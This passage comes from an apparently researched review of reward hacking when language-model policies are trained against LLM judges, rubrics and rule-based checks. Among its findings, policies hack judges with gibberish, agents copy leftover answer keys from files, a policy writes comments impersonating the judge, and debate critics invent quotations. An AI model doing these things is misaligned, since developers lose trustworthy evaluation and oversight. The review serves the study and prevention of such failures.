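LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74 percent of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19 percent, compared with a baseline of 42 percent. Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three had no clear bias. More capable models were not reliably fairer. The bias fell by 31.5 percent on average when the judges compared answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority result.

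These results depend on the two members of each pair being equally good, which two other LLM judges, GPT-5 and Gemini, decided. If both judges missed a flaw, a model that noticed it would seem biased. Yang and colleagues checked their method on deliberately difficult cases, where it agreed with a panel of three experts 80 percent of the time.

Other measurements have found self-preference to be more uniform. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. This included models whose answers the other judges ranked near the bottom. Yang and colleagues tested a different subject with a different method, so the direction of the bias may depend on either.

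Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) attributes the bias to familiarity. A language model tends to give higher ratings to text it would have predicted, and it predicts its own writing best. If this is right, the bias should extend to similar models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of this among four judges of images and text built on Qwen models. Nine of the twelve ratings they gave one another were higher than expected. A model trained on another model's writing may also get higher ratings when the other model, or a related one, is the judge.

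When DeepSeek's policy grades its own work in group-relative training, all the answers in a group are its own, so subtracting the group's mean reward cancels any fixed bonus for familiar writing. But self-preference may still give the model's most typical answers a slightly larger bonus than its unusual ones. Training would then reinforce the model's existing habits, and an original answer would need to be clearly better to get the same reward.

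### Convincing people

People also judge answers by how plausible they seem when they lack the time or information to check them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human feedback in the usual way to train models to answer questions about long stories and write programs, and gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether the models' answers were correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, and people became worse at spotting wrong answers. The result became a standard example of reward hacking against human judges.

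Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that, in the story task, the program had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, without the story, so it had little to go on except how persuasive the argument sounded. When they repeated the original training, the policy answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

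Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the experiments with the full stories and a newer Llama model that could read them. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy barely rose above chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result therefore depended on both the older model and the missing text.

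Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people or the programming experiment, where the program had also cut off about a third of the task descriptions. Wen told them that human judges in earlier research had not seen the full stories either. They reply that those judges had other help, and that the paper did not mention the restriction. They still think it plausible that training on human approval leads models to mislead people, but they think the measured effect is too large.

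The corrected experiment helps interpret the hidden-anchor study. With the full stories, the policy could raise its reward by answering correctly, and training taught it to do so more often. Zhou's policy had much less room to improve, since even a perfect reward raised its accuracy by only 3 points. Convincing errors may therefore spread fastest where a policy cannot easily learn to give better answers. Developers are in roughly that position when they train a policy on problems near the limit of its ability, which are also the problems for which they are least likely to have an answer key.

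## Learned judges compared with hand-written tests and rubrics

When a task has an answer key, developers don't need a learned judge, because a program can compare each answer with the stored one. For short answers in mathematics, learned judges are easier to game than such a program, so they are not a cure for reward hacking. In Wang's experiment on school arithmetic, the weakest judge came to accept almost everything while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the reward came from the true answers. But rule-based checks also make mistakes, and they cannot score most of what people ask a language model to write.

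### Right answers that a program rejects

A rule-based check for mathematics finds the final answer in the policy's output and uses a long list of hand-written rules to decide whether it equals the stored answer. The rules may match 1/2 with 0.5 but fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours, or an angle of 0.5π with 90 degrees. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) notes that its checker could still go wrong on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

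Huang and colleagues measured how often rule-based checkers make mistakes. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics collections and had GPT-4o mark them against the stored answers. Two people marked a sample of 1,000 answers and agreed with GPT-4o almost every time. The researchers ran three rule-based checkers on the answers from a strong reasoning model. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was right more than 99 percent of the time. But the checkers rejected 14 percent of the right answers on average, and 22 percent in one of the harder collections. On general science questions, one checker rejected more than half. The checkers rejected more right answers from stronger models than from weaker ones, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are complicated and can take many forms.

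Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones. A policy can respond honestly by writing its answers in a form the checker recognises, and Egashira and colleagues found that systematic rejections mostly slowed learning. The harm is greatest on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem once in eight attempts and the checker rejects that one answer, all eight get the same score and the policy learns nothing from them under group-relative training.

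### Passing a test without solving the task

A rule-based check covers only what its author thought of. Software tests, for example, run a program on a few inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A policy can pass by writing a program that stores the expected results and returns them, even if the program would fail on every other input. A policy that can open and edit files may also be able to change the test or read the answers.

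*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes such failures in systems that review contracts and code. One model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the version that scores best, which creates optimisation pressure without training any weights. In early runs, the agents found the expected answer for the current case in files left over from previous evaluations and copied it. They passed all 47 cases on a test of contract analysis, but the same system passed only 68 percent without access to files. An LLM judge scored this test by comparing the outputs with the expected answers, so a learned judge does not protect against agents that can read and copy those answers.

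Wahi noticed the cheating because one of the 47 expected answers was wrong. To match it, the agent had to report a full stop in an ordinary preamble as a serious breach, which no honest reading of the contract would produce.

Another failure came from a default value in the error handling, which nobody had thought of as part of the objective. The system was revising the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and one of its edits replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote text that the scoring program could not read, so the program entered a 3 for every rating. The reference ratings were closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s that the judge usually gave, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system selected the version with no rubric as the best so far.

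### Letting a model check the rejected answers

One way to recover right answers is to run the program first and send only the answers it rejects to a learned judge. Huang and colleagues used this method to get the 2.3-point gain over rules alone described earlier, but training took about 26 percent longer. On science questions, where the rules missed more right answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

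On the dataset used for training, the judge in that experiment recovered about half of the right answers that the rules had rejected, but 30 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong. These errors did little damage at first because the rules had already accepted most of the right answers, so over 98 percent of all accepted answers were right.

However, this arrangement doesn't protect the judge from nonsense, because a meaningless answer always fails the rules and so always reaches the judge. After about 450 training steps, the policy learned to hack the fine-tuned judge by answering with a lone "{" or long strings of gibberish, and the reward rose sharply. On another set of problems, using that judge lowered the benchmark average from 58.7 to 55.5 percent.

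xVerify-3B, a judge that classifies an answer as right or wrong without writing out any reasoning, did much better. The main kinds of nonsense fooled it at most about 1 percent of the time. When the researchers trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the score based on GPT-4o's marks, and the policy kept improving on a competition benchmark with known answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge's written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chance to sway the verdict.

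This seems to conflict with the experiments by Liu and colleagues, in which policies quickly hacked the judges that did not reason. But xVerify only had to compare an answer with a stored one, while their judges had to assess open-ended replies. Reasoning probably helps more when the judge has to work out what a good reply would be.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared policies trained with rule-based and model-based checks and found that a strong model-based check matters most when the answers are difficult to verify. A program can handle answers that are mostly plain numbers, but a developer may need a judge for long expressions with many equivalent forms, even though the judge's mistakes will be harder to notice.

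### DeepSeek's change of method

DeepSeek made the best-known decision to avoid learned judges. When it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it said it had not used neural reward models to train R1-Zero, the version produced by reinforcement learning alone. It had found that the model being trained may hack such reward models during large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken extra computing and complicated the process. Instead, programs checked mathematical answers and ran code against tests. In training the final R1, DeepSeek still used reward models to score helpfulness and harmlessness, which programs could not check.

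By 2026, DeepSeek was relying more on learned judges. In DeepSeek-V4, the policy grades its own work on tasks that are hard to check. This only partly reverses the company's earlier approach, because these tasks have no stored answer and DeepSeek no longer uses single-number reward models for them.

### Two ways to game a rubric

Rubric-based grading combines a hand-written list of criteria with a learned judge that applies them. A policy can therefore gain undeserved reward either by getting the judge to mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or by meeting the criteria with an answer that is poor in ways they don't cover.

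*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) reports an attempt to measure the two separately. Researchers at Scale AI trained a 7B Qwen model on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, GPT-4o mini judged one run and the stronger gpt-oss-120b judged the other.

A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which took no part in training, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Any difference between the panel's score and the training judge's score must therefore come from how the judges applied the rubric. On the original policy's answers, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of the medical criteria and 76 percent of the science criteria. The stronger judge agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

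Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had just started crediting. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science, so by the end most of the apparent progress was judging error. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not rise. The 14B and 32B policies exploited GPT-4o mini about as much as the 7B policy did.

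The panel can be wrong too. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, its members scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. The stronger training judge did just as well, so the panel may have been wrong to reject some of the credit that judge gave during training. GPT-4o mini scored about 75. Results were similar on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The score of the policy trained with GPT-4o mini rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while that of the policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

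The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit by cause. In 36 percent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, the judge might accept an answer that mentioned only the benefits of a drug when the criterion required both benefits and risks. In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the exact claim. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria with several parts might prevent many of these errors with either judge.

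### Knowing when to stop

Running three leading models throughout training is expensive, so the Scale AI researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They showed the policy the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how much less probable it found those answers when they removed the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

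x is the question, y is an answer written with the rubric in view, and π is the probability the policy gives the answer, averaged per token on a log scale. Δ starts well below zero and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted.

In all four runs, Δ rose and fell with the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the training score kept rising long after both peaks. A developer could therefore use Δ to decide when to stop without a second judge. But Δ measures progress towards the answers that the rubric encourages, so it can't show whether those are the right answers.

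### What the rubric leaves out

To test the rubric, the researchers had the panel rate medical answers from 1 to 7 without using it. They compared the original policy with the one trained against the stronger judge.

| Quality | Original policy | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
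| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on most questions. The judges were the same three models both times, so the difference comes mainly from what the rubric asked them to consider.

The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and less than 4 percent of their weight depended on whether the answer's statements were true. When writing a rubric, a doctor can list what a good answer about anaemia should mention, but can't list every false or irrelevant thing a bad answer might add. During training, the share of criteria for including something that the policy met rose from 28 to 43 percent, while the share it met of those for avoiding faults fell slightly, from 52 to 50 percent. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

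Factual correctness scores fell partly because the answers were longer. As answers met more of the content criteria, they contained more false claims, but false claims did not make up a larger share of all claims. The rating scale counted errors, giving a 5 for one or two false claims and a 3 for three or four, so a much longer answer with the same error rate would score lower. The panel was also instructed to rate a short, accurate answer above a long one with several mistakes. That preference is sensible for medical advice, but it means the original policy won partly because of how the researchers defined quality.

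A better judge still helped. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.3 points after training with GPT-4o mini as the judge and by about 1 point with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively. The researchers have not yet trained on rubrics with more penalties for false and irrelevant statements, which is the obvious next experiment.

### When the flaw is known in advance

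In real training, researchers have to infer which of a judge's flaws a policy is exploiting. Wang and colleagues' test environment, published in June 2026, avoids this by adding a known bonus to the judge's score. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight cases.

Once the policy had found the bonus, it usually began exploiting it more often within a short time. In five of the six cases, the share of answers containing the rewarded feature rose by at least 40 percent over the next 100 steps. The exception was a rigid format that the policy had trouble producing. When asked for that format, the untrained model produced it 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. A small model's limited skill may therefore hide a flaw in the reward that a more capable model would exploit fully.

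Results from this environment also show that a benchmark with an LLM judge can fail to detect the damage. One policy learned to praise itself while training on instructions. Its score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 31.7 to 23.7, while the score of a policy trained without the bonus rose to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the other policy 8.5, so a developer who used only Arena-Hard would have picked the wrong policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewarded the same tricks.

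### Long lists of rules

Adding criteria to a rubric to cover omissions can make a judge less strict. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a judge may find a violation when it checks one rule but miss it when it checks a list containing that rule.

In one case, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the reply says that it is generally safe and that the parent could try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged a violation when it checked the reply against only a rule prohibiting regulated advice. When it checked the reply against 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, including that one, it found no violation. In another case, a reply tells someone who feels "a bit buzzed" to take over the driving from a drunker friend. When gpt-oss-120b checked only the rule against encouraging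 illegal behaviour, it flagged the reply. With all 57 rules, it judged that the reply encouraged safe behaviour.

When the judges were inconsistent, they were nearly always more lenient with the full list, and the inconsistency grew with the length of the list in every model tested. Leniency is the more dangerous kind of error for reward hacking. Checking each rule separately would avoid the problem, but with 57 rules and eight answers to a prompt, it takes 456 calls to the judge instead of eight.

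The medical experiment suggests that the problem is more serious in some settings than in others. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges grade one criterion at a time instead of the whole rubric, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Their instructions required an explanation and a verdict for every criterion, and most of the criteria concerned whether an answer contained something specific. A judge can probably find a missing symptom in a long list more reliably than it can recognise a breach of a broad rule about advice. An average can also hide changes in individual verdicts that cancel out.

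Liao and colleagues found that training the judge and clarifying the rules reliably helped, but asking the judge to reason in a structured way did not. Wahi, however, found that four rounds of changes to a code-rating rubric brought no lasting improvement in how often the judge matched the reference scores. Having the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact matches from 43 to 52 percent. This change is easy to make, but the evidence for it is weak because it added only five matches across 54 code collections, or three compared with the original rubric, and a model had produced most of the reference scores.

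### Using programs for part of a rubric

Developers can also reduce a judge's workload by having a program check some criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* describes a system that does this for questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as the time on a clock, a language model copies the value from the policy's answer and a program compares it with the stored answer. The language model never sees the stored answer, so it cannot copy that by mistake. A judge handles the criteria that need interpretation.

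The researchers allowed the program to check only values that appeared in the answer. Otherwise the model could reduce a complicated judgement to "true" and pass it to the program, making a learned judge's opinion look like an exact check. They also set the whole reward to zero if an answer failed an essential criterion, so a policy could not make up for a serious error by adding optional details.

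A test on 1,000 deliberately bad answers measured how much the program helped. The table shows how often the system gave undeserved credit for a criterion.

| Type of answer | Judge alone | Program where possible |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| Irrelevant | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Wrong but plausible | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Written to fool the judge | 21.2% | 18.0% |

Both versions were about 95 percent accurate on ordinary answers, so testing accuracy on those alone would not have shown the benefit. But the benefit is modest. A model still has to find the value in the answer, and an answer written to fool it can make it report a value that isn't there. The rate for answers written to fool the model rose from 18.0 to 22.4 percent when it could see the stored answers and the images.

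Policies trained with the mixed reward scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than policies rewarded only by a rule-based check of the final answer, because the rubric also rewarded intermediate steps that the final answer did not reveal.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ignoring a random selection of the criteria each time, so that the policy can't rely on any particular criterion being applied. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps them comparable.

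The researchers explain the idea with a short calculation. Let w be a criterion's weight, and δ the difference between an answer's result on that criterion and the group's average. An answer's lead over its group is the sum of wδ over all the criteria. If each criterion has a probability f of being absent, then

$$\text{average lead} = (1-f)\sum w\delta, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum w^2\delta^2$$

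Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one on a single criterion worth 4 points and the other on four criteria worth 1 point each. With f at one half, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from an answer that does one thing to please the judge than from an answer that is better in several ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

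One experiment tested dropout, which leaves out some of the grading criteria at each training step. GPT-4o mini judged Qwen3 models of three sizes during training, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded their answers to questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8B model's science score from Claude peaked at 67.5 percent and then fell by more than 21 points. Its late-training average was 50.4 percent, compared with 57.4 percent when half the criteria were left out at each step. In medicine, dropout raised the late-training average from 28.2 to 30.1 percent.

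Dropout slowed the decline, but the science score still fell by 16 points. The peaks were also similar, at 67.5 and 69.8 percent in science and 31.2 and 31.5 percent in medicine. A developer who could identify the peak and stop there would do better than one who used dropout and kept training, so dropout is most useful when a developer can't tell when quality has peaked.

Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, which makes randomly dropping criteria less effective. If two criteria both reward a clear structure and each independently has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group raises that to half, and it improved the results for every model size. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Putting more weight on the criteria that best separated the answers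 also did worse, possibly because those were the ones the policy was learning to game.

Dropout also can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. If almost all the criteria in a rubric reward adding content, a random half of them usually will too.

### Fixed safeguards around a judge

Wahi proposes keeping the judge but not letting it make the final decision. In the system described in September 2026, one model diagnoses failures, another proposes changes to the instructions, and a third reviews the proposals. None of them can read files or apply a change. A program limits the size of each change and checks that the output format still works. It can reject a change that the reviewing model approved, and the model cannot reverse that rejection.

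The system also sets some cases aside and reverses any change that lowers the pass rate on the rest. It includes a case that no honest agent can pass, modelled on the accidental one that exposed the copied answers, so a perfect score triggers an investigation instead of a promotion. Over about 50 rounds of optimisation, these safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 89 to 33 percent.

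This is one engineer's account of small tests that did not include a comparison with a system lacking the safeguards. In the largest test, the score on held-out cases rose by 10.5 points, or two of 19 cases. The safeguards are most convincing against clear-cut faults, such as a stolen answer key or a broken output format.

Hand-written tests are less useful against changes that raise the judge's score without breaking any rules. In one of Wahi's examples, the optimiser filled an agent's explanations with terms the judge scored highly. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23 to 80 percent, but the agent was no better at finding defects. Held-out cases may not reveal this either, because the same judge scores them.

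A learned judge is a poor replacement for a rule that covers the task. It is more useful where a rule would miss most of what matters, although the judge's own weaknesses then become part of the reward.

| Reward | What it misses | How a policy can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | Right answers in an unexpected form, and anything the author did not test | Storing expected results, reading the answers or changing the test |
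| Judge with a stored answer | Some right answers in a complicated form | Symbols, gibberish or stock phrases that the judge accepts |
| Judge without a stored answer | Errors in fluent, plausible work | Convincing mistakes, flattery or self-praise |
| Rubric applied by a judge | Faults that no criterion mentions | Long answers that touch on everything, or that half meet a criterion |
| Program first, judge for the rest | Faults in whatever the judge still handles | Tricks aimed at the judge or at the model that extracts values |

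## Helping the judge with critics, debate and retraining

Premise 4 is that developers can keep the judge strong enough as the policy improves. They could keep switching to a stronger judge, but the strongest model a developer has is often the one in training. Assisted judging uses that model to help the judge. A critic, often a second copy of the policy, looks for mistakes in each output and reports them to the judge. The judge then only has to decide whether each reported mistake is real. If the policy gets better at writing convincing errors, the critic should also get better at finding them.

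A developer can also retrain the judge on the outputs that fooled it, but this requires a source of correct verdicts on those outputs.

### From debate to code review

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of setting models against each other in front of a judge. In this zero-sum game, two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information.

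The theoretical argument for debate extends the one about P and NP. A judge with limited time who checks a single answer can settle questions in NP, such as whether there is a route that visits every town exactly once. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in certain board games. Nobody has time to examine every possible game, but a judge can watch one game between perfect players and see who wins. Trained models are not perfect players, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that debate works with them.

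Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two agents competed to convince it.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested model-written critiques without an opposing debater. People looking for flaws in summaries found about 50 percent more of them when they could read a model's critiques. In one example, a summary said that a story about a king took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it took place in a video game. Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But the researchers found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to tell good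 answers from bad ones. A model may therefore be able to detect a wrong answer without being able to explain to the judge why it is wrong.

OpenAI then tried critics on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, on human ratings of its critiques. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Because the same contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, they knew what a good critique had to mention.

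CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers spent a median of 50 minutes on each example. It was also tested on answers to general questions that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem in one of these answers, a contractor agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem was serious. Second raters working without critiques marked down only 6 percent of the answers first rated flawless as severely. This comparison slightly favors CriticGPT, because the 24 percent covers only answers it had flagged.

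CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer false ones. McAleese and colleagues showed that critics help people judge, but they did not train a programming model on the improved ratings, so they did not test whether this help reduces reward hacking.

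### When a critic helps a model judge

An AI judge can't always make good use of a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers. In the comparison condition, the stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it unopposed. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer.

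The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs. In those pairs, the judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed roughly the same. Reducing false positives is more useful for training, since accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. A critic can give a judge something specific to check, such as an input that makes a program fail.

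In the other two pairs, the critic had no measurable effect. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and once the judge had the critic's opinion, it summarised that opinion and did much less checking of its own. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it classifies answers better than the judge does and the judge verifies the critic's claims. This is a plausible hypothesis rather than an established result, because it rests on five pairs and the three successful ones also contained the most capable models. A developer can easily test both conditions before training.

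A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. But Elasky and colleagues trained neither side, and training changes what both sides write.

Earlier attempts to train debaters mostly used reading questions with two possible answers and assigned each debater a side, so a model might have to defend an answer it would not have given. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported success after a previous attempt had brought no significant gain. This work measured success by the judge's accuracy, but the policy's own answers matter more for reward hacking.

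### Google DeepMind's debate study

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured both. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the problems itself, slightly more than the model being trained could at the start, but that model soon overtook it.

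The policy played two roles. As the generator, it wrote a solution. As the critic, it read the solution and wrote a short critique. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was right. To get a finer score than yes or no, the researchers asked the judge eight times. If a fraction r of the verdicts favoured the generator, the rewards were

$$\text{generator's reward} = r, \qquad \text{critic's reward} = 1 - r$$

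If six of the eight verdicts accept the solution, the generator gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. About half of each batch trained the model as a generator and the other half trained it as a critic. The rewards did not depend on the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results and to train a separate policy for comparison.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
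|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. The absolute gain was only 2 points, based on three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 percent probability that debate's peak was higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

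After the peak, accuracy fell with the judge alone, even as the reward kept rising, but it levelled off near the peak with a critic. This matters more than the 2-point difference, because a developer without the answers could not find the peak and stop there.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

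$$\text{MCC} = (a - b)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here a and b are the shares of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, p is the share of all answers that are right, and q is the share of all answers the judge accepts. A judge that accepts 45 of 50 right answers and 10 of 50 wrong ones has a coefficient of 0.70. If training teaches the policy to get 45 of the 50 wrong answers accepted too, the coefficient drops to 0. In the DeepMind experiment, the coefficient fell steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed stable for much longer when the judge had a critic.

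The policy trained with only the judge learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or an opposing critic. About 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training. It also used authoritative language and claimed that problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy trained with a critic still took shortcuts and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed, but it did not develop a habit of impersonation.

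Training with debate was slower because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and because only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. They also tried simpler remedies without a critic. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking. Making the policy write short numbered steps lowered the peak and made the later decline steeper.

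### Why the critic needed a word limit

The reward of 1 − r rewards the critic for every rejection, even when the rejected answer is right. At debate's peak, about three quarters of the solutions were right, so a critic that only exposed real errors to a perfect judge could win about a quarter of the games, and it had to mislead the judge to win more.

In early experiments without a word limit, the critic did this by writing at length. The judge favoured long critiques, the critic won on nearly every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the reward in proportion to the excess. The limits did not apply to the critic's private reasoning. Training remained stable at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game.

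The limit may also prevent useful criticism, because a hundred words can point out a wrong sum but may be too few to explain a subtle gap in a long argument. The researchers expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some way.

The critic's instructions restricted it less than its reward did. One version of its prompt told it to put truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training, the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. It then behaved just like a critic that had been told to make the strongest case against the solution. Some of its objections were to steps the generator had skipped, and others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

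The reward also overrode bad instructions. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it did so at first, and once wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. It then learned to ignore the instruction, because right answers won more often, and reached about the same peak accuracy. This was a mild test, since a prompt is easier to train away than a goal the model has learned.

In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they tolerate a dishonest critic because developers would deploy only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. The comparison works as long as the judge can tell a strong case from one that is merely forceful. They concede that their critic often fell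 short of the ideal, for instance by demanding in capital letters that the judge reject a solution.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. On its own, this judge failed quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and adding a further round in which the generator answered the critic slowed it more. With both, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic. The extra round had not helped the normal judge.

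This is the most direct evidence for premise 4, because the policy's ability made up for much of what the judge lacked. But the debates were poor. The critic invented quotations and claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator answered in capital letters and accused the critic of dishonesty. Kenton and colleagues still found that the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a reply.

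A critic may also be better at classifying solutions than at guiding the judge. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the generator and trained the critic with true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so itself, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

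### Tricks that carry over to new problems

The study also compared rewards on the training problems with rewards on unseen problems. The policy trained with true answers earned much higher rewards on the training problems. The gap was much smaller when the policy was trained with the judge, with or without a critic.

The small gap suggests that the model learned a general skill instead of memorising its training data, which usually reassures developers, but here part of that skill was convincing the judge. A model can add a comment impersonating the judge to its solution to any problem, whereas a method for solving one kind of equation helps only with that kind. When Kenton and colleagues used just a fifth of the training problems, the gap widened a lot when solutions were graded against the true answers, but only a little when the judge graded them. They conclude that learning to convince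 a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics. If so, holding back some problems won't reveal reward hacking unless the developer also has correct answers to them, and a few hackable tasks in a large training set could affect behaviour on many others.

### A debate in which the judge got worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a generator and a critic on competition mathematics. The trained model was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. The generator's accuracy rose and, with the weaker judge, ended between the results from using the judge alone and from using true answers. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic learned to condemn everything in harsh language. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed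 with the solution and then denounced it in its final statement, when the generator could no longer reply.

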